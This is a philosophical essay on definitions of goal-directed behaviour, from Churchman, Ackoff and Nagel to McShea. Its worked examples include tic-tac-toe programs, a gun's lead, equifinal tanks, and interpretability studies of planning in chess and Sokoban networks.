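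Ackoff (1962), in *A definitial note on cooperation, conflict, and competition*, sets out measures that fit this example, and quantities of this kind underlie the account that he and Emery later developed in *On Purposeful Systems*. The probability of choice, *P*, is how likely the individual is to take a given course of action. The efficiency of that course, *E*, is the probability that it produces a given outcome. The relative value of the outcome, *V*, is its value to the individual in that environment. If food has a value of 1, the expected value for the two routes is

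*P*ᴀ*E*ᴀ + *P*ʙ*E*ʙ = 0.81

In this paper Ackoff says that an individual is in a "purposeful state" if it has some probability of choosing each of at least two courses of action, at least one outcome has value for it, and the courses are all somewhat efficient for that outcome, but not equally so. This is closer to "purposive" as defined here than to his later sense of "purposeful", because it involves choosing between means and does not require a change of ends.

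These conditions give odd results for the two routes. If A and B both succeeded 90% of the time, the animal would not be in a purposeful state, because its choice would not affect the outcome. Churchman and Ackoff's 1950 definition does not require the choice to matter, and two equally good routes would clearly satisfy it. Blocking A would also leave B as the only route with any efficiency. The animal would then cease to be in a purposeful state when it shifted to B, even though that shift would be the clearest evidence that it was pursuing the food.

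The measures also do not distinguish the animal from the clockwork mouse while A is open, since both have the same probabilities of choice and the same efficiencies. The value of food cannot distinguish them if the experimenter estimates it from how often they go to food, because the cam would produce a frequency too. They differ in how the probability of choice changes when the efficiency changes. When the efficiency of A falls from 0.9 to 0, the animal's probability of taking it falls from 0.7 to 0.05, while the mouse's stays at 0.7.

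This difference remains even if the animal is deterministic. Someone with a complete description of its brain might predict every turn it will take, but the predictions would still include the shift to B after the experimenter blocks A. A complete description of the mouse would include no such shift. Given the full description, we would no longer think the animal might have turned either way on a given trial, but its choices would still depend on what works.

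### How finely to describe acts and circumstances

An observer always leaves something out. Churchman, in his example of the stove, puts two burners in the same morphological class if their temperatures are within, say, 5 °F of each other. Ackoff defines the state of a system as the set of its relevant properties, and says that which properties are relevant depends on the purpose of the research. Most people would treat a building as static, he points out, but a civil engineer studying how it deforms might treat it as a system that changes. (Researchers who measure goal-directedness in artificial agents have met formal versions of the same dependence.)

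The judgement about a machine therefore depends on the description, but it is not arbitrary. Once the observer has said which acts count as different and which conditions must stay the same, whether the machine has two acts with one product is a matter of fact. An observer can still choose a bad description, such as one that ignores the thermostat's contact merely because its case is shut. Observers go wrong when they adjust the description for each case to get the judgement they expected, for example by recording the contact in the thermostat but not the cam in the mouse.

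An observer can use obstacles to decide how finely to describe acts, counting two acts as different if something can stop one without stopping the other. A wall across route A blocks it but leaves route B open, so running along A and running along B are different acts. Running along the left side of A also differs from running along the right, since a brick can block one side and leave the other clear. But a millimetre's difference in the rat's path does not count if the experimenter has no obstacle small enough to block one path without blocking the other.

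Whether an animal has alternatives can depend on the level of detail at which we describe its behaviour. A rat with a strong habit may step round a brick in route A but keep returning to A after the experimenter has walled it off. The rat has alternatives within the route, but its choice between routes does not depend on which one is open. Experimenters therefore need to say whether the obstacle blocked the route partly or completely.

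## Whether programmed game players are purposive

A board game suits Churchman and Ackoff's definition better than a maze does, because an experimenter can set up exactly the same position as often as they like. Ackoff classed a computer that plays tic-tac-toe and checkers as purposive in his 1971 sense. He holds that it chooses its means, but not which game it plays.

He gives no argument that the computer chooses its means, and its playing two games does not show that it does. A computer that played only tic-tac-toe would be goal-seeking in his classification. Adding checkers would put it in a higher class, even though it would play tic-tac-toe exactly as before. If the program has only one reaction to each board, a second game gives it a second set of reactions, much as a night setting gives a heating system a second temperature.

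Letting the computer pick the game would not help much either. A computer that tossed a coin to choose between tic-tac-toe and checkers would pursue different goals in the same state, as Ackoff's purposeful systems can, but few people would say that the coin gave it a will. To find a choice of means, we should look at a single position in a game.

### One position with two winning moves

The squares of a tic-tac-toe board are numbered from 1 to 9, row by row. X has squares 1, 3 and 7, O has 5, 6 and 9, and it is X's turn.

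| X | 2 | X |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | O |
| X | 8 | O |

Square 2 completes the top row and square 4 completes the left column, so either move wins at once. These are two structurally different acts with the same product. Square 8 loses to a competent opponent, because O then takes 4 and completes the middle row. Whether a program has both winning acts available depends on how it picks its move.

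The table compares four programs. One checks the empty squares in order and takes the first that completes a line, so it never examines square 4 in this position. Another finds every winning square and picks one at random. A search program tries each move on an internal copy of the board, scores the results and plays the best move, or the first it found if several tie. A blind program picks any empty square at random. The last column gives each program's move if the experimenter closes square 2 and the program receives a list of the squares still open.

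| Program | Plays 2 | Plays 4 | Plays 8 | With square 2 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest winning square | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Random winning square | 50% | 50% | 0% | 4 |
| Search, first best move | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Blind | 33% | 33% | 33% | 4 or 8 |

If we hold the complete state of each program fixed, the lowest-square program and the search program fail the 1950 definition, because each has only one possible act in this position. The two random programs pass if their randomness is genuine. The definition then counts the blind program as purposive, although nothing in that program refers to lines or winning, and excludes the search program, which never misses a win.

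A random tie-break therefore cannot create purpose, just as the Geiger counter could not in the thermostat with two heaters. The program that picks a random winning square does all its selecting when it finds the winning squares, before it makes the random choice.

Closing square 2 is a better test. Every program except the blind one then reliably plays 4, so the moves of these programs depend on what works. The lowest-square program passes even though it did not examine 4 while 2 was open. In this respect it resembles Ackoff's electronic rat, which turns left only after turning right has failed.

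### Search, and a table that plays the same moves

The usual search method in two-player games is minimax. It scores a win for X as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and assumes that O will always choose the reply that is worst for X.

1. The program lists the legal moves, which are 2, 4 and 8.
2. It tries 2 and then 4 on its copy of the board. Each completes a line, so each scores +1.
3. It tries 8, after which O can take 2 or 4. If O takes 2, X takes 4 and wins, for a score of +1. If O takes 4, O wins, for −1. The program assumes the worse reply, so 8 scores −1.
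4. It plays a move with the highest score.

When the search program plays 2, it has therefore already worked out what would have happened after 4 and after 8.

Minimax can follow tic-tac-toe to the end of every game, but chess is far too large for that. Programs modelled on AlphaZero, a system that learned chess by playing against itself, sample the possibilities instead. As *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) explains, a neural network gives each move a probability and estimates how good each position is. The search then explores both promising continuations and ones it has explored less. A move that looked good at first can rank lower once the search finds a strong reply, so the final choice depends on the search results as well as the initial ranking.

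A program that does no searching can play the same way. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation*, Nagar and Tan (2026) generated all 5,478 legal tic-tac-toe positions and recorded the best moves in each according to minimax. A computer could play perfectly by looking up the board in a table that holds one of those moves for each position. If the table followed the search program's tie-breaks, no opponent could tell the two programs apart, however many games they played. The table's entry for this position is "2". The search that filled the table compared 2 with 4 once, and the computer does not repeat the comparison when it plays.

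An experimenter can tell the two programs apart by closing square 2. The search program leaves 2 off its list and plays 4, while the other program finds 2 in its table and repeatedly tries the closed square. A programmer could repair the table by adding entries for closed squares. This position alone would need seven entries, one for each combination in which at least one of the three squares is open. The larger table would pass this test but fail the next one its programmer had not foreseen.

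For any finite list of tests, some lookup table would pass them all, so behaviour alone can never prove that a machine compares alternatives. Unlike the search program, though, the table has to grow with each new kind of obstacle. Chess has too many positions for a table to hold an entry for each, so strong play in unfamiliar positions is good evidence of some general procedure. It is weaker evidence of search, because rules of thumb might do nearly as well.

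### Whose purpose winning is

One could say that winning is the programmer's purpose and that the program only serves it, as Jonas said of the torpedo. The search program lends this view some support, because its goal depends on a single word that somebody typed. If a programmer changes "highest" to "lowest" in its last step, the program will search just as thoroughly but play 8 and let O win.

The best reply is that the programmer's purpose explains too little. Someone who writes a chess program wants it to win but may have no idea which move wins, and may lose to the program every time. An opponent who knows what the programmer wanted still does not know why the program gave up a knight on move 20. Someone who thinks the programmer's purpose is enough could answer that a trapper's purpose explains a trap, even though the trapper does not know which animal it will catch. That answer explains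 the program's goal but not how it chooses moves to reach it, and a trap makes no such choices.

In Ackoff's view, the machine selects the means. The lookup table is a problem for this view because another program selected the moves beforehand. The view is more convincing if we limit it to programs whose move depends on the results they find. A critic could object that a deterministic search program only computes the one move its rule allows. But that move still depends on what wins, just as the animal's choice of route depended on what worked when its usual route was blocked. So a search program does seem to select its means, although somebody else gave it the end.

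In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) asked when it is useful to predict a machine's behaviour from goals. His main example was a chess-playing computer, towards which one could take three "stances". From the physical stance, one predicts its moves using the state of its circuits and the laws of nature. From the design stance, one predicts them using its program, assuming that nothing breaks down. From the intentional stance, one predicts that the computer will make the most rational move, given its goals and information.

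Dennett thought that the best chess computers of 1971 had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so a human opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent person. He applied the same method to a mouse that can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, whose choice we can predict without knowing anything about its training. He called the decision to use this intentional stance pragmatic. The decision does not depend on who made the machine or on whether its operations are deterministic, and the same person can use one stance when playing against the machine and another when repairing it. He limited his claim about the computer, calling its rationality "pinched and artificial" because it does nothing except play chess.

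In the tic-tac-toe position, an observer taking the intentional stance can predict that X will win, but not whether X will play 2 or 4. Anyone who has read the search program can predict 2. The design stance therefore works better here, though it may be of no practical use in chess. Dennett's answer thus depends on the size of the game and on what the observer can calculate, so a machine would stop being an intentional system for anyone who managed to follow its program.

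A defender of talking about goals can reply that following the program leaves something out. The lowest-square program, the search program and the lookup table have very different instructions, but all play a winning square. Someone who traced each separately would predict every move but might never notice what the moves have in common. In Churchman's terms, the goal defines a functional class. This is a good defence of talking about goals, but it does not distinguish the table from the search program. Dennett could accept this, since he was not trying to identify a mechanism.

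Dennett acknowledged that predictions from the intentional stance fail where a machine's design has a weakness. An opponent who finds such a weakness has to lower their estimate of the machine's rationality.

### Looking ahead in the Leela network

The rules a neural network uses to pick its moves emerge in training, so researchers cannot tell from the code whether the network compares alternatives. They have to examine its internal activity.

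In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The engine normally combines this network with a tree search, but they switched the search off, so the network had to pick a move in a single pass. From 900,000 puzzles, they kept about 22,500 that the network solved and a weaker version did not. They then looked in the network for signs of the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply.

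The researchers changed a small detail of each puzzle, such as a single piece, and copied the network's activity for one square from the altered puzzle into its run on the original. Copying the activity for the square where the later move would land often made the network much less likely to find the correct first move. In one layer, the average effect was equivalent to reducing the first move's probability from 50% to 13%. Copying the activity for most other squares had far less effect. A simple classifier could also identify the later move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained copy of the network.

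*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) reports similar information in a very different kind of player, a model trained only to draw its own next chess move. Classifiers could identify both the opponent's reply and the follow-up from the model's internal activity. This result alone shows that the information is present, not that the model uses it, so the copying experiment on Leela is stronger evidence.

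Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela compares several lines of play or only looks ahead along one. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that it considers more than one sequence of moves and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, traced the internal pathways that support different candidate moves in a newer Leela network and found that they run largely in parallel. In one position where White could checkmate at once with the queen, the network gave that move a probability of 28.8%, but gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and 26.1% to another queen move.

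So a network can represent the winning move alongside the alternatives and still pick a different one. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that this is common in the Leela network that Jenner's group had studied. They applied the network's final, move-picking step to its unfinished computation after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles too. When the researchers gave the network the positions that followed the correct move and the move it had picked, it estimated better winning chances after the correct move in 97% of cases.

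Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that it had learned to prefer safe play. To test this, they altered the network's activity to counteract that preference, and it then found the correct move in 71.7% of the puzzles. In these positions, the network had an alternative and information about where it led, but chose out of habit. An opponent using Dennett's intentional stance would have wrongly predicted the sacrifice.

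### Two routes in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. It resembles the rat's maze more than chess does, because a box can often reach its target by more than one route. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of what its moves would do. They counted it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

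The researchers trained classifiers to predict from the network's activity where the player would walk and which way it would push each box. They then built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long route. By default, the network took the short route. The researchers added the activity pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the direction of the long route at its start. They counted a trial as a success if the network then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they added random patterns of similar strength.

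| Success rate by layer of the network | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's path | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's path, random patterns | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's path, random patterns | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

In these levels the researchers changed only the network's internal state, so the results show that it can reach one outcome by two different routes in the same environment. But the researchers, not the network, selected the long route. Bush and colleagues' examples of the network planning while walls appear and disappear are more relevant to selection, and they closely resemble blocking a corridor in the rat's maze. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans also consists of examples, in which it drops an unworkable route and forms a longer one, so this evidence is less secure than the success rates.

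*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the plan inside a network of this kind can be used to predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later explained much of how such a plan forms. Paths grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, which lets another path take over. The network therefore selects paths by their predicted results, although no programmer wrote that procedure.

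Taufeeque and colleagues also gave the network a box with two equally good paths, one going down and then right, the other right and then down. Both paths were active in the network at first, but each suppressed the other, and within a couple of steps only the slightly stronger one remained active. When the researchers cut the connections between them, both stayed active. The network's connections favour down over right, which breaks the tie in the same way as the search program's rule of keeping the first of several equally good moves. The network therefore represents two means to one end, even though it consistently picks the same path.

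The network usually takes the shorter route because a short path connects the box to the target sooner. Although training penalised every step, the strength of a path inside the network does not reflect its length. The researchers used the effect of timing to make the network take the longer of two paths.

### Language models as players

Language models can play games without special search machinery. Nagar and Tan used their table of best moves to train three small models at tic-tac-toe, rewarding correct answers. The models improved greatly, and the best chose the right move about three-quarters of the time. But training mainly made information already in the prompt, such as whose turn it was and how full the board was, more prominent in the models' internal activity. Strategic facts, such as the need to block a line, became no easier to read from that activity.

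The models also chose corresponding moves on rotated or reflected boards only about 57% of the time. Nagar and Tan take this as a sign that the models had not learned the game's symmetry. But even a perfect player can fail this test when a position has several best moves. If we reflect the board in the example so that squares 2 and 4 change places, the search program still plays 2, which corresponds to 4 on the original board.

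They read the models' activity at the end of the prompt, so they would have missed any comparison of moves made while a model was writing out its reasoning. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) uses that written reasoning to reconstruct which moves and replies models considered in the game four-in-a-row. The models looked less far ahead than people do. Once the analysis accounted for how many alternatives a model considered, looking further ahead explained none of the remaining differences in performance.

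Churchman and Ackoff's definition requires several means but doesn't require them to be long, so the number of alternatives a player considers matters more than how far ahead it looks. But a model might list three moves in its written reasoning and then play one for some other reason. An experimenter could test this by editing the reasoning so that the favoured move appears to lose, then checking whether the model plays a different one.

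## Definitions that vary the circumstances instead of the act

Churchman and Ackoff looked for different acts in the same environment. Several philosophers of their generation instead changed the environment and asked whether the outcome stayed the same. By these philosophers' definitions, a thermostat can be goal-directed even though it has only one reaction to each temperature, because it keeps a room near 20 °C on both mild and cold nights.

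In the 2024 survey *Teleology*, Tugby explains the two properties these philosophers relied on. A system is plastic if it can reach its goal by different causal paths or from different initial positions. It is persistent if it changes its behaviour when something deflects or blocks it, and so keeps heading for the goal. A rat is plastic if it finds the food from any corner of the maze, and persistent if it takes another corridor when the experimenter shuts the first. An experimenter can test for both properties without knowing anything about the mechanism inside.

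### One gun under three definitions

If an anti-aircraft gun's shells take two seconds to reach an aircraft's flight path, the gunner has to aim ahead of the aircraft by the distance it covers in two seconds. This lead is 100 m at a speed of 50 m/s, 200 m at 100 m/s and 300 m at 150 m/s.

Richard Braithwaite, in *Scientific Explanation* (1953), began with a system in a given initial state and a set of conditions around it. Together these determine a chain of causes and effects, which either leads to the goal or does not. He used the term "variancy" for the class of all sets of conditions that lead to the goal, and he called behaviour plastic if this class has more than one member. Here the initial state is a trained gunner at a loaded gun, and the conditions include the aircraft's speed and the wind. A gunner who hits the aircraft at all three speeds has a variancy of at least three members.

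A gun clamped at a lead of 200 m also has some plasticity. If the aircraft is 20 m long and a hit anywhere will do, the clamped gun hits at every speed from 95 to 105 metres per second, in sunshine and under cloud. Any reliable process tolerates some differences in its surroundings, so nearly everything is plastic to some extent. Braithwaite could correctly say that the clamped gun is much less plastic than the gunner, but this treats the difference as one of degree, when only the gunner is aiming.

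Gerd Sommerhoff had already proposed a stricter condition in *Analytical Biology* (1950). He called a response and the state of the environment at the same moment "directively correlated" with respect to a later outcome if some earlier variable affects both, and if only matching pairs of values lead to the outcome. For the gun, the response is the lead, and the state of the environment is the aircraft's speed while the shell is in the air. The earlier variable is its speed a moment earlier, which the gunner sees.

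| Lead | Aircraft at 50 m/s | Aircraft at 100 m/s | Aircraft at 150 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | hit | miss | miss |
| 200 m | miss | hit | miss |
| 300 m | miss | miss | hit |

If lead and speed varied separately, only three of the nine combinations would hit. Lead and speed match because both depend on the same earlier speed. The clamped gun now fails, since its lead is fixed. A gunner also fails on any shot where the pilot accelerates after the gun fires, because that change comes too late to affect the lead.

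Sommerhoff's requirement that *only* matching pairs succeed conflicts with the different-acts criterion. If the gun can hit the same aircraft with either a flat shot or a high, slower one that needs a longer lead, Churchman and Ackoff would count these as two means to one end. Read literally, Sommerhoff's condition makes the extra means a defect, because two responses now succeed at the same aircraft speed. He could avoid this by grouping both settings as "a setting that hits", but his definition would then not distinguish a gunner with one way to hit the aircraft from a gunner with two.

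Ernest Nagel, in *The Structure of Science* (1961), described goal-directedness as compensation among the parts of a system. In Tugby's account of the scheme, each part (*A*, *B*, *C* and so on) has a variable for its state, and the environment can have one too. *G* is the goal state, which for the gun is being on course for a hit.

1. The system is in *G*. The aircraft is flying at 100 metres per second and the lead is 200 m.
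2. One variable changes in a way that would take the system out of *G* if the others stayed as they were. Nagel called this a primary variation. If the aircraft speeds up to 150, a shell fired with the old lead will pass 100 m behind it.
3. Another variable changes to compensate. The gunner increases the lead to 300 m, and the system is in *G* again.

The system is goal-directed with respect to *G* if its parts compensate in this way over some range of primary variations. The wider that range, the more goal-directed the system. Nagel's scheme also fits the regulation of water in a mammal's blood. Bedau describes how the kidneys remove water and the muscles release it so that the level stays near 90%. When the animal drinks, both rates change and the level returns to about 90%.

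Nagel added that the variables must be independent, or "orthogonal". At any one moment, within limits, each value of one variable must be compatible with every value of the others. The gun meets this condition because no law of physics prevents a lead of 100 metres while the aircraft is flying at 150 metres per second, even though the shot will miss. Nagel needed the condition to exclude some very simple objects that also return to one state after a disturbance.

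### The marble and the independence condition

A marble in a bowl returns to the bottom from any side, and a pendulum disturbed by a gust of wind settles back to its lowest point. Both are plastic and persistent. Nagel saw that if they counted as goal-directed, almost every process would, and the term would no longer distinguish anything.

His condition seems to exclude the marble because the marble's displacement and the force that pushes it back are not independent. When the marble is 2 cm from the centre, gravity and the slope of the bowl determine the force. In a steam engine, by contrast, the governor's arms can spread by any amount at any engine speed if an engineer unhooks the governor. Whether the spread matches the speed therefore depends on how someone has connected the governor to the engine.

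Bedau objected that Nagel never made clear which variables had to be independent, and found a counterexample for each reading of the condition.

| What has to be independent | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| Any two variables that govern the system | A pendulum on a rubber band, whose length changes with the temperature, passes |
| Two restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob above a magnet passes |
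| Two restoring forces that are also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles fail, since each reacts only to the water in the blood |
| The deflecting and the restoring forces | Most working goal-directed systems fail, since they keep the two in balance |
| The same, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about | The marble passes, since smashing the bowl ends the balance |

The last reading is Nagel's own, from his reply to an earlier critic, and it is the one the governor illustrates. One could defend it by saying that unhooking a governor leaves two working machines, while smashing a bowl leaves no bowl. But this defence needs a rule for when the parts are still intact, and "intact" comes close to meaning "able to do its job", the kind of notion Nagel wanted to explain without mentioning goals.

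Requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and correction also fails to exclude nonpurposive systems. Bedau imagines one pendulum hanging from another, with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This system is very complicated, but it still only swings. The independence condition therefore either fails to exclude the marble or also excludes something Nagel wanted to keep.

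Requiring negative feedback is a better way to exclude the marble, since a bowl has no feedback mechanism. Tugby treats feedback as a mechanism that would satisfy Nagel's condition. But the requirement also excludes the frog's strike, which is too fast for any correction. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, explain that the biologist Ernst Mayr instead called a process "teleonomic" if an internal program governs it, and "teleomatic" if it follows from natural laws alone, as the marble's rolling does.

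Tugby also considers accepting that the marble is goal-directed to a small degree. Nagel's scale allows this, and the marble compensates for only a narrow range of disturbances, since it will not return to its bowl from the floor. But the width of that range is an odd measure of goal-directedness. A marble returns from further away in a salad bowl than in an eggcup, yet nobody would call it more goal-directed for that reason. There is also no obvious way to compare a thermostat's range of temperatures with a gunner's range of speeds.

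Nagel later became less sure of the boundary between goal-directed and other behaviour. *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, by the philosopher Patrick Suppes, quotes him on how people before Newton regarded falling bodies and rising smoke as goal-directed. Nagel then left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis, and whether the same system might count as goal-directed or not depending on the analyst's assumptions.

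### Equifinality in open systems

Bertalanffy argued that organisms show equifinality because they are open systems, which exchange matter or energy with their surroundings. Such a system can reach the same steady state from different starting points. In his favourite example, a whole sea urchin embryo and half of one can each grow into a complete larva.

A tank with a tap and a drain shows how this works. Suppose the tap adds 10 litres a minute and the drain removes a tenth of the water each minute. If *V* is the volume in litres, then

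d*V*/d*t* = 10 − 0.1*V*

The volume stops changing when the two flows are equal, at 100 litres. After half an hour, a tank that starts empty holds about 95 litres and one that starts with 300 litres holds about 110, so both are approaching 100. In a closed system, such as two sealed tanks with a pipe between them, the final levels depend on how much water there was at the start.

So equifinality separates some open systems from closed ones, but it does not separate goal-directed systems from the rest, since nothing in the tank is seeking 100 litres. If someone opens the tap to 20 litres a minute, the tank settles at 200 litres, and nothing opposes the change. In a tank with a float valve, the rising float closes the inlet, so the level stays near the mark even if the supply pressure rises or the drain leaks faster.

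Reaching one state from different starting points is therefore not the same as reaching it under different conditions, although "plasticity" covers both. Tugby, following the philosopher Justin Garson, notes that Braithwaite meant different environmental conditions, not merely different positions in one environment. On that reading, the marble is a weaker example of plasticity, because if someone tilts the table by 10°, it comes to rest at a new spot on the bowl, much as the tank settles at a new level.

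This helps, but not enough. The simple autopilot with a weak left engine also settled in the wrong place, 6° off its heading. And someone who considers the marble purposive can say that its end state was always the lowest point of the bowl, wherever that is, rather than a particular spot on the china, and that the marble still reaches it.

### Which end state is the goal

Scheffler also objected to Braithwaite, separately from his point about missing targets, that many descriptions fit wherever a system ends up. When a cat crouches at a mousehole, under some conditions a mouse comes out and the cat catches it, so the crouching is plastic with respect to catching a mouse. Under other conditions somebody puts a saucer of cream within reach and the cat drinks it, so the crouching is also plastic with respect to getting cream. By Braithwaite's definition, the cat may therefore be crouching at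 the mousehole in order to get cream.

Tugby gives the domestic example of a baby who cries at night and whose parents sleep through it. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle. It got none of these, so we cannot tell from its actual behaviour which one it was crying for.

The natural reply is to ask what would have happened in other circumstances. If the owner blocks the hole, the cat probably leaves, but if the owner throws away all the cream, the cat stays. Its crouching therefore depends on the mouse and not on the cream. Nagel sometimes put his own account this way, saying that if there had been more water in the blood, the kidneys would have changed their activity accordingly.

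Tugby reports an objection from the philosopher Lowell Nissen, which uses Scheffler's example of a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If it were freezing outside and somebody opened the door, the dog might feel the cold and stay in, although it had been pawing to get out. One could add "provided that the dog's goal does not change" to the definition, but this uses the word that the definition is supposed to explain. Tugby suspects that "under ideal conditions" has the same fault, because we would have to know the goal to know which conditions were ideal.

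An experimenter can avoid choosing ideal conditions by opening the door in all weathers and recording when the dog leaves. The dog might leave on every day above −10 °C and stay in on colder ones. That is more complicated than "its goal is to get out", but it is a good description of what the dog pursues without presupposing a goal.

Tugby's deeper question is what makes it true that the dog would leave. If the answer is that the dog wants to get out, the definition is circular. For a thermostat, the wiring makes such a claim true, and an engineer can describe the wiring without mentioning a goal. For the dog, it is presumably the nervous system, although nobody can yet give the corresponding description. Tugby does not rule out an answer of this kind, but thinks it far from obvious how to give one.

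Other philosophers have looked for the goal inside the system. Frederick Adams held that a system under feedback contains a representation of its goal, such as the position of a thermostat's dial. Tugby replies that a thermostat has nothing like a mind, so calling the dial a representation may be only a metaphor. Calling it a reference state instead still leaves open how far from the device the goal lies. A working thermostat keeps both its metal strip and the room near 20 °C, and stops the pipes from freezing. If someone drains the pipes, the furnace runs as before, so protecting them is not the goal. But if someone holds a candle to the strip, the furnace stays off while the room freezes. By this test, the thermostat's goal is to keep its strip near 20 °C, and keeping the room warm is only its owners' goal.

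The different-acts criterion is open to the same objection. The rat's left and right turns have reaching the food as a common product, but both also get the rat out of the starting box and tire its legs. Churchman and Ackoff need the same kind of experiment to find out which of these the rat is pursuing, such as moving the food or giving the rat another way out of the box.

### Fields around the system

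Daniel McShea, a biologist at Duke University, has proposed that a goal-directed system gets its direction from its surroundings rather than from within. In his account, the system moves within a larger "field" that covers both its starting points and its detours. For a torpedo, the field is the sound spreading from a ship. For a bacterium, it is a gradient of food, and for a person feeling along a wall for the light switch in a dark room, it is the shape of the wall. The torpedo shows persistence because the sound reaches it wherever it strays, and plasticity because the sound reaches many launching points.

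The account does not explain why different things behave differently in the same field. When a living bacterium and a dead one are in the same food gradient, only the living one moves up it. So a field may be necessary for goal-directed behaviour, but it cannot be its only source.

Babcock and McShea (2024), in *Agency as Internal Control*, still hold that external fields direct goal-directed behaviour, but they treat agency as a matter of degree, set by how many fields an agent contains and how deeply these are nested. They also argue that determinism would not undermine agency. On this view, a person differs from a bacterium in having many layers of internal direction, not in having several acts available in one complete physical state.

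### Measuring persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea turned the two properties into numbers. To measure persistence, they compare the share of moves that go towards the goal with the share that chance would produce. If *G* of *N* moves go towards the goal, and a randomly moving object would make a share *R* of its moves in that direction, then persistence is

*P* = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

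This is 0 for random movement and 1 if every move is towards the goal. For plasticity, they plot the length of the path against the starting distance and fit a straight line with slope *S*. Plasticity is

*Q* = 1/*S*

Something that always heads straight for the goal has a slope of 1 and so a plasticity of 1.

They applied the measures to recordings of *E. coli* in a channel along which the concentration of an attractive chemical rose steadily. The bacterium swims straight for a while, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again, and its runs are longer when the concentration is rising. Along most of the channel, persistence was about 0.04, which means that about 52 moves in 100 went toward the higher concentration, compared with 50 for random movement. This slight bias is enough to carry bacteria up the gradient, though slowly.

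Their other subject was a person who searched 40 times for a heat source under a metal plate, moving one finger along the lines of a grid. Persistence was mostly between 0.08 and 0.47, and was higher within about four grid units of the source, where the person could feel the warmth. The person's plasticity was only 0.176, compared with 0.714 and 0.502 in two calculations for the bacteria. Lee and McShea rightly warn against reading much into the comparison. The person had to find a single point and spent much of each path searching before there was any warmth to follow, whereas the bacteria only had to cross a line, and the calculation left out those that never crossed it.

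The two scores for the bacteria illustrate Scheffler's problem. The attractant was most concentrated at position 0 in the channel, but the bacteria scored 0.714 when the researchers set the goal as a line at position 300 and 0.502 when they set it as a line at position 100. Nobody thinks the bacteria were swimming to either line, or that they preferred the one further from position 0. As Lee and McShea acknowledge, one has to know the goal before using the measure.

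A marble in a bowl of honey would score higher than both subjects. It rolls slowly and directly down the side without overshooting, so every move is towards the bottom, and its persistence and plasticity are both about 1. Lee and McShea offer the measures only for systems that people already agree are goal-directed, and they set no score above which a system qualifies, so the marble does not refute the measures. The measures could be used to compare the persistence of two species of migrating bird, or of a tired person and a rested one, but not to determine whether the marble is goal-directed.

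### Basins and target sets

In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), an essay from the AI alignment literature, Alex Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move into a small "target" set of configurations from anywhere in a larger "basin of attraction", even if something disturbs it on the way. For the thermostat, the basin is every temperature from which the furnace can bring the room back, and the target set is the range from 19 to 21 °C. A ball in a valley also qualifies, although it is the kind of case Nagel tried to exclude. A satellite in orbit does not, because a nudge leaves it in a slightly different orbit and nothing brings it back.

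Flint treats a thermostat and its room, or a builder and a house, as one system, so he does not have to decide where the agent ends. He counts the ball in a bowl as an optimising system too, and asks how such systems differ. One difference is whether a very small change could give the system a new target. Turning a dial does this to a thermostat, while the ball's target moves only if someone tilts or reshapes the bowl. This contrast seems more useful than Nagel's independence condition, although it concerns how easily someone else can redirect the system, not whether the system is pursuing anything.

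### Where the two families disagree

A thermostat meets every definition that varies the circumstances, but not the one that requires different acts. Bennett's *Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives a reason to exclude it. A single mechanism explains everything a thermostat does. Instead of saying that it tries to keep the room close to 68 °F, we can say that its switch closes at 66 °F and opens at 70 °F, and explain that switching without treating 68 °F as a goal. The case for mentioning a goal is stronger for a rat that can reach its food by running, climbing or swimming, because the goal brings several kinds of movement under one description.

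Nagel would not have taken this as an objection. He thought that scientists could in principle replace all talk of goals with talk of mechanisms. If so, thermostats are not special just because the replacement is easy in their case. He also thought the two kinds of talk differed mainly in which end of a process they emphasised. Simon therefore lists him among those who tried to analyse "function" without referring to purposes.

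Some behaviour also counts as purposive under definitions that vary the act but not under those that vary the circumstances. The clockwork mouse with a cam has two means to one end if the observer ignores the cam, but it does not adjust when the experimenter shuts a route, and it misses the food if it starts from another corner.

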